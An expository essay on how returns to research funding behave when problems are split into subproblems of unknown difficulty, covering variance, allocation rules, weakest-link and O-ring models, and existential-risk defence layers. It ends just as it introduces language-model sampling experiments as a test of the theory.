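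Dividing a problem does change the slope if it also narrows the uncertainty. If people knew the difficulty of each part to within a factor of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, w would be half as large. Each doubling would then add 10 points instead of 5, but the increase would be spread over only half as many doublings. The slope would be steeper because people knew more about the parts, whether or not the parts were bundled.

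The formula also assumes that the funder commits each share in advance and leaves it in place even after its subproblem is solved. A funder who moves resources from solved subproblems to unsolved ones makes faster progress. With many subproblems like those in the example, this funder solves half the bundle after about 570 units instead of 1,000. Marginal value at that point is about 14% higher than B/(Rw), for the same reason that it fell slowly in Cotton-Barratt's parallel work.

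### How far actual returns stray from the expected curve

With a single all-or-nothing problem, an expected benefit of 50% means that the funder gets everything or nothing. With 100 independent subproblems, the funder gets something close to 50%. The difference shows up in the variance of the share solved. If each subproblem has a chance p of success and any two successes have a correlation of r,

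variance of the share solved = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n]

The share is an average of n successes and failures. Each has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair has a covariance of r times that. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the formula. When r = 0, the share's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When r is above 0, it cannot fall below p(1 − p)r, however many subproblems there are. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, in percentage points for p = 0.5.

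| Number of subproblems | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 27.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 27.4 |

With r = 0.3, the outcome for 100 subproblems is about as uncertain as the outcome for three independent ones, and adding another 900 hardly reduces the uncertainty.

Even without correlation, the curve is less smooth over short stretches than these figures suggest. In the example of 100 subproblems, a doubling of resources solves 5 on average, but the standard deviation is 2.2, so one doubling might solve 3 and the next 7. With 10 subproblems, any given doubling has a 60% chance of solving none. Someone estimating the slope from a field's recent record would need many solutions in each doubling.

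Success on the parts of a bundle is likely to be correlated when they share an obstacle. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies an inventor who divides effort among several approaches without knowing which could work or whether the problem is easy or hard. In a hard problem, even a sound approach takes longer to succeed, so a failure on one approach makes every other approach look less promising. Wu finds that under the best strategy, the inventor sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which never happens when the difficulty is known. The approaches in this model are alternative routes to one breakthrough, so their benefits don't add up, but a shared difficulty would link subproblems similarly.

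Suppose a field is equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy field, the funder's resources have a 77% chance of solving each subproblem, and in a hard one they have a 23% chance. This gives p = 0.5 and r = 0.3. The share solved in a bundle of 100 will almost certainly be near 77% or 23%, even though the expected share is 50%. But early results become very informative. If the funder solves only two of the first ten subproblems, the odds that the field is hard are about 1,600 to 1, and the expected share for the other 90 drops to 23%. If the subproblems had been independent, the funder would have learned nothing about the rest from those ten results.

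A shared difficulty doesn't necessarily make returns jumpy, though. Suppose the 100 subproblems are all ten times as hard as expected, so that their difficulties span 0.1 to 100,000. The curve moves to the right, and the funder is 16.7 points behind expectations through most of the range. But each doubling of resources still adds about 5 points, so the marginal value is hardly affected. Returns become jumpy if the difficulties differ little from one another. If all 100 were within a factor of two of each other, a funder who split resources evenly would solve nothing for a long time and then everything within one doubling.

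Whether this spread matters depends on the funder. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, observes that agencies usually score proposals one at a time and fund from the top of the list until the money runs out, which ignores how the chosen projects' risks combine. But he also points out that it isn't obvious that a public agency should mind risk. A funder who cares only about expected benefit has no reason to prefer 100 independent subproblems to one problem with the same expected curve. Buzzacchi also argues that spreading risk doesn't necessarily lead agencies to fund riskier projects, as is commonly believed. It could even have the opposite effect, depending on how much of each project's risk the rest of the portfolio can offset.

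### One subproblem with most of the benefit

When the benefits differ, a large number of subproblems is no guarantee of smoothness. If subproblem i holds a share sᵢ of the total benefit, the 1/n in the variance formula becomes the sum of the squared shares:

variance of the share of benefit obtained = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r) Σ sᵢ²]

Suppose that one of 100 independent subproblems holds half the benefit and the other 99 divide the rest equally. The sum of the squared shares is 0.25, compared with 0.01 when all are equal. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is therefore 25 points instead of 5, about the same as for four equal subproblems. With an even split of resources, the 99 small subproblems together add about 2.5 points in each doubling, while the large one adds 50 points at some unknown moment. The expected curve is the same as if all 100 were equal, and so is the expected value of one more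 unit of resources.

This is why Cotton-Barratt excludes heavy-tailed benefits from his argument about fields. For a field with one outstanding discovery to make, he recommends returning to the single-problem model, or perhaps combining the two models.

Very uneven benefits appear to be common. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% in each set captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. They conclude that a funder's returns will still vary substantially even with a large number of projects. They also argue that a technology programme with many economic failures may still be good, since the few big successes matter most.

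For 100 independent subproblems at p = 0.5, those percentages give a standard deviation of at least 8 points at the low end and 15 at the high end. These are minimums because they treat the top ten subproblems as equally valuable, and in a skewed distribution the top few are usually worth much more than the rest of the ten. The data record what inventions earned, which is only an indirect guide to what solving a field's open problems would be worth.

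If benefits follow a Pareto distribution, adding subproblems can reduce the spread very slowly. With equal benefits and no correlation, having 100 times as many subproblems divides the standard deviation by 10. The same increase typically divides it by only about 4.6 with a Pareto exponent of 1.5, and by about 2.2 with an exponent of 1.2. If the exponent is below 1, the largest benefit typically remains a substantial part of the total however many subproblems there are.

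### Dividing resources among unequal subproblems

An even split is no longer the best when benefits differ. Suppose that subproblem i has benefit Bᵢ, a difficulty between xᵢ and yᵢ, and a range of width wᵢ = ln(yᵢ/xᵢ). If it receives Rᵢ, the marginal value there is Bᵢ/(Rᵢwᵢ). As long as two subproblems have different marginal values, moving resources from the lower to the higher increases the total. The best split makes them all equal, which gives

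Rᵢ proportional to Bᵢ / wᵢ

A subproblem with four times the benefit should receive four times the resources. If two have the same benefit but the possible difficulty of one spans a factor of 1,000,000 and that of the other only 1,000, the second should receive twice as much, because each doubling of resources covers twice as large a share of its range. The likely difficulty of a subproblem doesn't by itself affect how much it should receive. Ranges of 1 to 1,000 and 100 to 100,000 both span a factor of 1,000, so two subproblems of equal benefit with these ranges should receive equal amounts, even though the second is probably 100 times as hard. The exception is when the funder can't give the harder one more than 100 units. It would then have no chance of being solved, and the money should go to the easier one.

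Cotton-Barratt had conjectured that when people know the benefits of a field's subproblems but not their difficulties, the best policy is to work on all of them in parallel "with resources proportional to the[ir] benefits". He offered no proof, but referred readers to later posts in the series. His conjecture follows from the formula above when every subproblem has a range of the same width. Otherwise, the formula adds a correction for width.

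His formula for marginal value, kB/z, from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), extends the comparison to a funder who learns from failure. The tractability k, here 1/ln(y/z), rises with continued failure because less of the range remains. Suppose two problems have difficulties between 1 and 1,000,000, and one is worth four times as much as the other. When 1,000 units have been spent on the less valuable problem without success, the rule of equal marginal values puts spending on the more valuable one at about 5,270 units, more than five times as much. If beliefs about difficulty follow a Pareto distribution with the same exponent for both problems, k is constant and the ratio stays at exactly four.

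The best split of resources adds little over an even split unless the benefits are very unequal. With two subproblems whose benefits are in the ratio of four to one, both with ranges of 1,000,000, the best split adds 1.4 points to the expected benefit, as much as having 21% more resources would. With one subproblem that holds half the benefit and 99 that share the rest, it adds 11.7 points, as much as having five times the resources would. Neither gain changes the slope, because any fixed set of proportions gives the same marginal value for the bundle at a given R, provided that every subproblem stays within its range.

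In practice, the funder has only estimates of the benefits, and their errors don't cancel out across a large bundle. Buzzacchi describes a result by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2014), who show that an agency disproportionately selects projects whose value it has overestimated. The selected projects therefore tend to deliver less than estimated, even if the estimates for all the candidates were right on average. Adding more subproblems makes the total more predictable but doesn't remove this shortfall. Vilkkumaa and colleagues find that reassessing a small fraction of the projects before the final choice can significantly raise the portfolio's expected value.

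## When total returns come close to linear

A bundle's total benefit rises in proportion to resources for as long as each further unit of benefit costs the same as the one before. This can happen while a field is still working through its easiest subproblems, when all its subproblems cost about the same, or when new easy subproblems replace those already solved. (Returns to a single problem can also turn linear, once visible progress reveals its difficulty.)

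### The straight start of a logarithmic curve

Suppose that a field has n subproblems of equal benefit, with known difficulties spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from x to y, and that people always take the easiest one left. As before, w = ln(y/x). Once they have solved a share s of the subproblems, the next one costs x × e^(ws). Adding up the costs so far gives

total resources R = (nx/w)(e^(ws) − 1)

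and solving this for s gives

share solved = ln(1 + wR/(nx)) / w

share added by one more unit = 1/(nx + wR)

When wR is much smaller than nx, the second line is close to 1/(nx), which doesn't depend on R, so returns are close to linear. When wR is much larger than nx, the second line is close to 1/(wR), the usual logarithmic result. The change happens around R = nx/w, where the next subproblem takes twice as many resources as the first, so marginal value has halved.

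In the field of 100 problems with difficulties from 1 to 125, this happens at about 20 units, after 14 problems. If the same range held 10,000 problems, it would happen at about 2,000 units, after roughly 1,400 problems. In this larger field, the first 200 units would solve 191 problems and the next 200 would solve 175, compared with 49 and 13 in the smaller field.

So a larger field can absorb more resources before returns diminish much. But in both fields, the straight part of the curve covers only about 14% of the benefit and less than 1% of the resources needed to finish everything. Cutting the same work into smaller pieces doesn't lengthen the straight part. If each of the 100 problems were split into 100 pieces, each a hundredth as hard, n would be 100 times larger and x 100 times smaller, so the straight part would still end at 20 units.

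The spread of difficulties has more effect on the shape:

| Hardest subproblem compared with the easiest | Share solved when marginal value has halved | Share of total cost spent by then | Share solved with half the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as hard | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 10 times | 30% | 11% | 74% |
| 100 times | 15% | 1.0% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0% | 0.0001% | 95% |

If returns were exactly linear, the last column would be 50%. A field whose subproblems differ by no more than a factor of two comes fairly close to that, while a field whose subproblems span six powers of ten has logarithmic returns almost throughout.

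The straight start also depends on knowing which subproblems are easy. A funder who divided resources equally among the 10,000 subproblems would solve none with the first 10,000 units, because none would yet have received the 1 unit that the easiest needs. If the funder took the easiest first, they would solve about 3,650 with the same 10,000 units.

### Similar costs and bottlenecks

If all the subproblems cost the same, w is zero and the share solved is R/(nx) until all of them are solved. Suppose the backyard pile of trash in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* is 1,000 truckloads, each costing $100 to remove. Each $100 then removes 0.1% of the pile, up to $100,000, after which more money has no effect.

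Kwa recommends dropping neglectedness for such problems and multiplying importance by "absolute tractability", the share of the problem that each extra dollar solves. The usual measure of tractability isn't constant here. Doubling spending from $1,000 removes another 1% of the pile, but doubling it from $50,000 removes the remaining 50%. Someone who measured tractability early and assumed it stayed the same would undervalue a dollar at the halfway point by a factor of 50.

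The commenter's objection about room for trucks matters when there is a deadline. If only four trucks fit in the yard and each takes five loads a day, the job lasts 50 days, and spending more than $2,000 a day doesn't speed it up. If the pile has to be gone in ten days, only 200 loads can leave in time, and spending more than $20,000 brings no further benefit.

The number of people who can do the work often limits research. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, compare a charity that distributes bednets with one that looks for new malaria treatments. They measure cost-effectiveness in multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In their invented example, the first $10 million for bednets does 1,100 times that much good per dollar and the next $10 million does 1,000 times, because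 the charity can expand into areas with only slightly less malaria. For the research charity, the figures are 2,000 and 500, since there may not be enough specialists to hire. Doubling the funding therefore adds 91% to the benefit from bednets but only 25% to the benefit from research. The example shows how a shortage of specialists can make returns diminish quickly even when there is plenty left to discover.

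### New problems at the easy end

A field can stay on the straight part of its curve if easy problems keep appearing. Cotton-Barratt thinks most fields gain questions as people work on them, but he doesn't model this. A simple extension of the easiest-first model shows how much difference these new questions could make.

Suppose that solving any of the 100 problems reveals two new ones, with difficulties drawn from the same range of 1 to 125. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 11. Once people have solved everything easier than 11, each problem they solve reveals, on average, one new problem below that level, so the difficulty of the next problem never rises above 11. The first 1,000 units solve about 300 problems, the next 1,000 about 245, and each 1,000 after that about 240. Without new problems, the first 1,000 units solve 80 and the next 1,000 only 14.

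This works only if enough of the new problems are easy. If each solution reveals fewer than one new problem on average, the field eventually runs out of problems. If every new problem is harder than the one that led to it, the resources needed to solve the next problem keep rising, though more slowly than before.

It also matters whether work or time produces the new problems. If 100 new ones arrive every year regardless of what anyone does, a budget of 1,000 units a year solves about 80 a year indefinitely. Total benefit is then linear over time. But doubling the annual budget solves only about 94 a year, so returns to a larger budget still diminish in the usual way. (With a large enough stock of fresh problems, a solver can also get linear returns by moving on after each failure.)

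### The mix of opportunities

Funders choose among opportunities that differ in benefit as well as cost. In the power-law model that gave the exponent η earlier, let q be the benefit per dollar, and let the room for spending at each level of q be proportional to q^p, where p is below −1. Working down from the best opportunities, funders reach level q after spending a total of

R = ∫ k t^p dt, taken from t = q to infinity, = −k q^(p+1) / (p+1)

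where k is a constant. Turning this around makes q, the marginal value, proportional to R^(−η), with

η = −1/(p+1)

| p | η | Marginal value after total spending doubles | Increase in total spending that halves marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2 | 25% of its old level | 1.4-fold |
| −2 | 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 2-fold |
| −3 | 0.5 | 71% | 4-fold |
| −3.67 | 0.375 | 77% | 6.3-fold |
| −11 | 0.1 | 93% | 1,024-fold |

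With a steeper density, opportunities at slightly lower levels of q can absorb far more money, so funders can spend much more before they have to accept much worse ones. Returns become exactly linear only in the limit where every opportunity is equally good, as in the example of the truckloads of trash.

If difficulties are log-uniform and benefits are equal, p = −2. Each doubling of difficulty contains the same number of problems, so halving q doubles the total cost of the problems at that level. Those problems also span an interval of q that is half as wide, so spending per unit of q quadruples.

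A pure power law has no best opportunity. As one reader of the forum post pointed out, if η is 1 or more and nobody has spent anything yet, the first opportunities are worth an infinite amount. The easiest-first formula avoids this because no problem is easier than x. Its marginal value is the same as on a pure logarithmic curve where people have already spent nx/w units, so total returns start out close to linear.

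It is less clear whether real opportunities are steeper than p = −2. Cotton-Barratt also doubted the logarithmic mix for reasons other than the supply of mediocre research. He told the post's author that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones should be about equally good. A new research area might also draw resources from existing research, which would make the differences smaller still. A newcomer might therefore face almost linear returns even in a field whose returns were logarithmic from the start.

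Bundling can also lower η if new parts become worth funding as spending grows. Suppose that ten regions each receive $1 million from other sources, and that marginal value in each is inversely proportional to the total spent there. An extra dollar is initially worth 10 in the best region, 9 in the next and so on down to 1. A funder who always spends where marginal value is highest can put in $3 million before it falls to 5, and $12.8 million before it falls to 2.5. The funder's own spending must therefore more than quadruple to halve marginal value from 5 to 2.5, whereas it would have to triple if only the best region were available. The earlier bundles kept the slope of a single problem because each subproblem received a fixed share from the start. In this example, returns move back towards the logarithmic curve once the funder is spending in all ten regions.

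### Where the funder's figures come from

Open Philanthropy estimated its η of 0.375 for GiveWell by fitting the curve to GiveWell's own projections, not by measuring lives saved at different levels of spending. GiveWell was too uncertain about those projections to want to defend them independently.

In 2020, GiveWell had found about $210 million of opportunities that it rated at least ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers to the global poor. Extending the curve with η = 0.375 gives about $380 million at eight times or better, while logarithmic returns would give only about $260 million. For 2021, GiveWell expected to find roughly $400 million. This rough check favours η = 0.375, although GiveWell had only recently started looking for opportunities in the lower range. A curve based on one year's list also can't account for later additions. Berger and Favaloro had expected $430 million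 at that level for 2022 but then estimated that GiveWell would find at least $600 million.

The evidence for logarithmic returns elsewhere is weaker. The forum post quotes the funder as treating returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and notes that the funder cites Cotton-Barratt's model for this. In 2021, Open Philanthropy described logarithmic returns only as its prior for research and advocacy, reasoning that such work depends more on people. Berger and Oehlsen repeated that prior in 2023. The funder's default therefore draws heavily on the theory and isn't independent evidence for it.

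Berger and Oehlsen give another reason why returns to the funder's own donations to GiveWell's charities diminish more slowly. GiveWell's median projection was that other donors would provide $421 million in 2024, enough to cover many of the best opportunities. If those donors don't react and η is 0.375, raising the funder's contribution from $100 million to $200 million lowers marginal value by about 6%. Doubling everyone's contributions would lower it by 23%. Other donors' money slows the decline much less for a funder that provides most of the money in a small field.

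Coefficient Giving still held this view in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), which raised the year's commitment from $175 million. The funder attributes the flatter curve partly to GiveWell's other donors and partly to the projects GiveWell supports, since health programmes are easier to scale up than research or advocacy. But it expects marginal cost-effectiveness to be lower than in the previous couple of years. GiveWell had already lowered its threshold from eight to six times the value of cash transfers. On the curve with η = 0.375, a drop of that size corresponds to slightly more than doubling annual funding.

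### When the first doublings buy nothing

Even work that scales well usually has costs that come before any benefit. One reader of Kwa's post had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisations working on it. Donors could pay to set some up, but it is unclear how quickly this could be done, and the reader doubted that returns at that stage would be logarithmic.

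COVID vaccines are a larger example. Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine costs $20 billion to develop and then $20 per person to deliver to 8 billion people, and that each person vaccinated adds the same benefit. The first 14 or so doublings of spending, from $1 million to $20 billion, vaccinate no one. The doubling from $20 billion to $40 billion pays for vaccinating 12.5% of people, the next another 25% and the one after that another 50%. Returns are linear from $20 billion until everyone is vaccinated at $180 billion, and each doubling in that range adds more than the last, which is the opposite of what people expect from diminishing returns.

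Early money can still be valuable. The commenter who raised the vaccine example notes that early work can attract later funding, which might make expected returns roughly logarithmic again. With COVID, it was obvious that far more money would follow anyway. In the example, if others are certain to bring the total to $100 billion, an extra $1 million vaccinates another 50,000 people, whether it is spent first or last.

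## Subproblems that must all be solved, and subproblems of which one is enough

In the additive bundles described so far, each solved subproblem contributes its own share of the benefit, whether or not the others are solved. But a spacecraft returns safely only if every critical system works, and a patient may need only one working drug out of several candidates. When every part is necessary, the returns to early work are much lower than in an additive bundle, and when one part is enough, they are much higher. In both cases the whole benefit arrives at once, so dividing the problem into parts no longer smooths the actual returns.

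### All or any

We can divide the earlier problem, with a difficulty between 1 and 1,000,000, into five independent subproblems, each with a difficulty between 0.2 and 200,000. If a funder splits total resources R evenly among them, each has the same chance of success, p = ln(R/(nx))/w, where n = 5, x = 0.2 and w = 13.8. If the benefit requires all n solutions, the chance of obtaining it is p^n. If one solution is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

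chance of success if all are necessary = p^n

chance of success if one is enough = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Total resources R | Additive bundle: expected share of benefit (p) | All five necessary | One of five enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.01% | 59.8% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 0.4% | 86.8% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 13.2% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 83.3% | 40.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

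The chance of solving all n necessary parts is p^n, where p is the chance of solving each one. The slope of p^n is n × p^(n−1), so doubling resources adds about n × p^(n−1) times as much as in the additive case. With five necessary parts, a doubling adds about 2 percentage points when p is 0.5 and about 18 when p is 0.9, compared with 5 at any p in the additive bundle. The funder needs about 167,000 units for an even chance of success.

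If one solution is enough, the multiplier is n × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is largest at the start. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 23 points, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 1.3. The funder has an even chance after just 6 units. (With very little money, an even split is a mistake. One unit divided five ways can't solve anything, but divided between two of the subproblems it gives a 13% chance.)

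### Gains per doubling and gains per unit

With five necessary parts, each doubling adds more than the last. That doesn't mean that each unit adds more than the last, because each doubling also takes twice as many units. The value of one more unit is

marginal value at R = n × p^(n−1) / (wR)

As R grows, the top of this fraction rises and so does the bottom. Setting the derivative to zero shows that marginal value peaks when p = (n − 1)/w, which happens at

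R = nx × e^(n−1)

When all five parts must be solved, the marginal value of research peaks at about 55 units, where the chance of success is still only 0.2%. After that, marginal value diminishes, but more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by 27% instead of by half.

Adding more necessary parts moves the peak in marginal value to a higher level of resources, which can make expected returns close to linear. Let Y be the total at which success is certain, here 1,000,000. When p is close to 1, p^n is approximately (R/Y)^(n/w), so the curve is nearly straight if n is about equal to w. With 14 necessary parts and the same total range, the chance of success is 23% after 250,000 units, 49% after 500,000 and 74% after 750,000. With 30 parts, the chance after 500,000 units is only 21%, and marginal value keeps rising until success is certain.

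But the near-straight line, like the logarithmic curve for one undivided problem, is an average over cases that each jump once from no benefit to full benefit. If spending is split evenly among five subproblems that must all be solved, there is no benefit until total spending reaches five times the difficulty of the hardest. If solving any one of them is enough, the full benefit arrives when total spending reaches five times the difficulty of the easiest.

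If all five parts are necessary, moving money from solved parts to unsolved ones reduces the total cost to the sum of the five difficulties. The hardest part usually accounts for most of that sum, so an even chance of success costs roughly 40,000 units instead of 167,000.

### Dividing resources among necessary parts

When every subproblem must be solved, the likely difficulty of a subproblem by itself affects how much money it should receive, unlike in an additive bundle. This is because the best allocation depends on the proportional increase in each subproblem's chance of success. For subproblem i, one more unit of money increases that chance by a proportion of 1/(Rᵢ ln(Rᵢ/xᵢ)). The width of the range cancels out, but the lower bound xᵢ remains.

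The earlier pair of subproblems had difficulties of 1 to 1,000 and 100 to 100,000. If both must be solved with a budget of 2,000 units, the harder one should receive about 1,410 and the easier one 590. This split gives a 35% chance of solving both, compared with 33% if each receives 1,000.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, study the same kind of product. Humanity has to survive each of several independent risks, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Improving a small chance can therefore help more than improving a larger one by more percentage points. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2%.

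In this model, each dollar spent on a risk adds a constant amount a to the chance s of surviving it. The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest s/a. If the chances of surviving three risks are 20%, 50% and 80%, and the whole budget can add 10 percentage points to any one of them, it should all go to the first. The chance of surviving all three then rises from 8% to 12%, compared with 10.4% for an even split.

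Elga and colleagues asked people recruited online to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The 2,072 participants whose answers they analysed spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling participants how many times larger each chance of survival would become with full funding didn't improve their choices. The model simplifies by assuming a constant return on each risk, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases. When the chances grow logarithmically, as in the two-subproblem example, the best split is less extreme.

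### Between adding and multiplying

An unsolved part doesn't always ruin everything. Suppose that each of n parts has a chance p of being solved, and that each unsolved part independently causes a disaster with probability h. A given part causes a disaster with probability h(1 − p), so the chance that none does is

survival = (1 − h(1 − p))^n

When h = 1, this is p^n, and every part is necessary. When nh is small, it is close to 1 − nh(1 − p), a straight line in p, so the contributions of the parts add. The table shows intermediate cases for ten parts.

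| h | Survival at p = 0 | Survival at p = 0.5 | Survival at p = 1 | Share of the gain obtained by p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 100% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 77.6% | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

Whether partial success helps much depends on h, the fraction by which each unsolved part reduces the chance of survival. At h = 0.05, solving the first of the ten parts adds 3.2 percentage points to the chance of survival and solving the last adds 5. At h = 0.5, the first adds 0.1 points and the last adds 50.

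The same difference appears in the returns to resources. If p rises by 5 points with each doubling of resources, as before, then at h = 0.05 the gain per doubling grows only from 1.6 points at the start to 2.5 at the end, so returns are still roughly logarithmic. At h = 0.5, the gain per doubling grows from 0.06 points to 22, but the gain per unit of resources still falls from the start. With ten parts in this example, the gain per unit rises at first only if h is above about 0.61.

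In the comments on a forum post about the experiments, a reader told Elga that multiplying the chances of survival hardly matters for realistic risks, because adding up the risk reductions gives nearly the right answer if each of two risks is 10% or less. Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the lower chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the higher one. If the lower chance is 80%, it is worth 24% more.

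That settles which of two small risks to work on, but not the shape of the curve for a long list of them. With a hundred parts and h = 0.05, survival is 0.6% at p = 0 and only 8% at p = 0.5, close to the result for ten parts with h = 0.5. The key quantity is nh, the expected number of disasters if nobody solves anything.

Protection against disasters often combines both kinds of subproblem. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. A catastrophe can kill everyone only if it gets past all three, so one successful layer is enough to stop it. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) sketches a model with several independent risks, each with its own layers. Humanity must then stop every risk, but needs only one layer to hold against each.

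Suppose there are ten risks, and each is blocked unless three layers of defense all fail. If each layer has an independent 50% chance of failing, each risk has a 12.5% chance of getting through, and the chance of surviving all ten is 26%. Halving the failure rate of one layer for every risk raises that chance to 52%. The choice of layer doesn't matter, as the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* points out for a single risk. If the layers fail 80%, 50% and 10% of the time, halving any of these rates halves the risk from 4% to 2%. This takes a reduction of 40 percentage points in the weakest layer but only 5 in the strongest, so the cheapest improvement could be in either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that society usually split its budget among all three layers.

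### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied similar bundles as public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whoever pays for them. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways individual contributions might combine. Varian illustrates them in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work put into it, efforts add up. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts, making the wall a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good.

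These models use amounts of effort rather than chances of success, which changes the returns. With a weakest link, a planner who spreads R evenly among n builders gets a wall of height R/n, so total returns are linear, but a single builder who adds a unit alone achieves nothing. Similarly, in research, if the benefit equals the share of work done on the least advanced part and the difficulties are known, a funder can advance all the parts at the same proportional rate. Benefit then rises linearly until total effort reaches the sum of the difficulties.

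Most of this literature is about whether people will contribute at all. In Varian's model, when efforts add up or only the best shot counts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. With a weakest link, free riding is impossible, so people match each other's contributions up to the level that suits whoever has the lowest ratio. Adding people with varied costs therefore tends to make an additive system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is least common with weakest links and most common with best shots.

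The drawback of matching is that if everyone else contributes little, contributing little is also the best response. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, note that experiments haven't supported the assumption that people settle on the highest level they could all accept. Funders who each look after one necessary part of a field could get stuck at low contributions in the same way.

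There are intermediate cases here too. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives less weight to the larger ones. With contributions of 2, 5 and 9 and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the total is 6.75, between the weakest-link value of 2 and the simple sum of 16. Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the whole range:

G = (Σ βⱼ gⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

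gⱼ is the jth contribution and βⱼ is its weight. For contributions of 4 and 16 with weights of one half, ρ = 1 gives the ordinary average, 10. Lowering ρ to −1 gives 6.4, and the result approaches 4 as ρ falls further. Raising ρ to 2 gives 11.7, and the result approaches 16 as ρ rises further. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of 4 × 16, which is 8. This case is the most like p^n because the contributions multiply.

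### The O-ring model

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the component that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, Kremer (1993) models production as n tasks whose qualities multiply. The worker on each task has a quality q, the average share of its full value that the good retains when that worker performs the task. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, so expected output is proportional to the result of multiplying all the qs. Halving quality in two tasks therefore cuts expected output by 75%, however good the other workers are. A firm also can't make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of a good one.

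A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a 50% chance of a mistake that removes a tenth of its value. The survival formula has the same structure, with q = 1 − h(1 − p). In the 50% example, p is 0.5 and h is 0.1. The expected value is the same whether h is the chance of losing everything or the share of value lost.

Kremer also notes that a waiter with a q of 0.97 could equally be described as performing three tasks, taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment, each with a q of about 0.99, and output would be the same. Likewise, because each piece is easier than the whole, splitting one necessary subproblem into three doesn't make success less likely unless the longer list includes new ways to fail.

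### When the parts succeed or fail together

All these formulas assume that the subproblems are independent. Correlation leaves the expected benefit of an additive bundle unchanged, but it raises the chance of success when every part is necessary and lowers it when one is enough. In the earlier field that was equally likely to be easy or hard, with a 77% or 23% chance of solving each subproblem, the chance of solving all five is 13.6%, compared with 3.1% if they were independent, and the chance of solving at least one is 86.4% instead of 96.9%. If the five always succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 50%, and the bundle would have the same logarithmic curve as a single problem.

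The arithmetic is the same as in Kremer's account of hiring. Improving one worker is worth most when the others are already good, so firms with good workers bid the most for another good one. With two workers of quality 0.9 and two of 0.5, matched pairs produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06 units of output, while mixed pairs produce 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90. But if the second worker is only a backup, like a second pilot, mixed pairs are better, with 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 expected successes against 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 for matched pairs.

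Correlation between solutions matters less when unsolved parts do little damage (low h). For ten parts of one field, which may be easy or hard, correlation raises the chance of survival from 5.6% to 15% at h = 0.5, but only from 77.6% to 78.3% at h = 0.05.

The disasters can also be correlated. Suppose a single event, with probability h, would turn every unsolved part into a disaster at once. The probability of survival is then 1 − h(1 − p^n). With ten parts and h = 0.05, someone who solves none has a 95% chance of survival, compared with 60% if the disasters were independent. Solving nine parts leaves the chance at 95%, because the one remaining part is enough for the event to cause a disaster.

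## Experiments in which language models attempt many problems

Experimenters can use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to test the theory of additive bundles under controlled conditions. They can give a model the same problem thousands of times, check every answer automatically and count the attempts. Success on each problem is all-or-nothing, the problems differ in difficulty, and every solution counts the same, so the total benefit of the bundle is coverage, the share of problems that the model has solved at least once. Much of the evidence comes from a public record by Brown and colleagues (2024), who had several models make 10,000 independent attempts at each problem.

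### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

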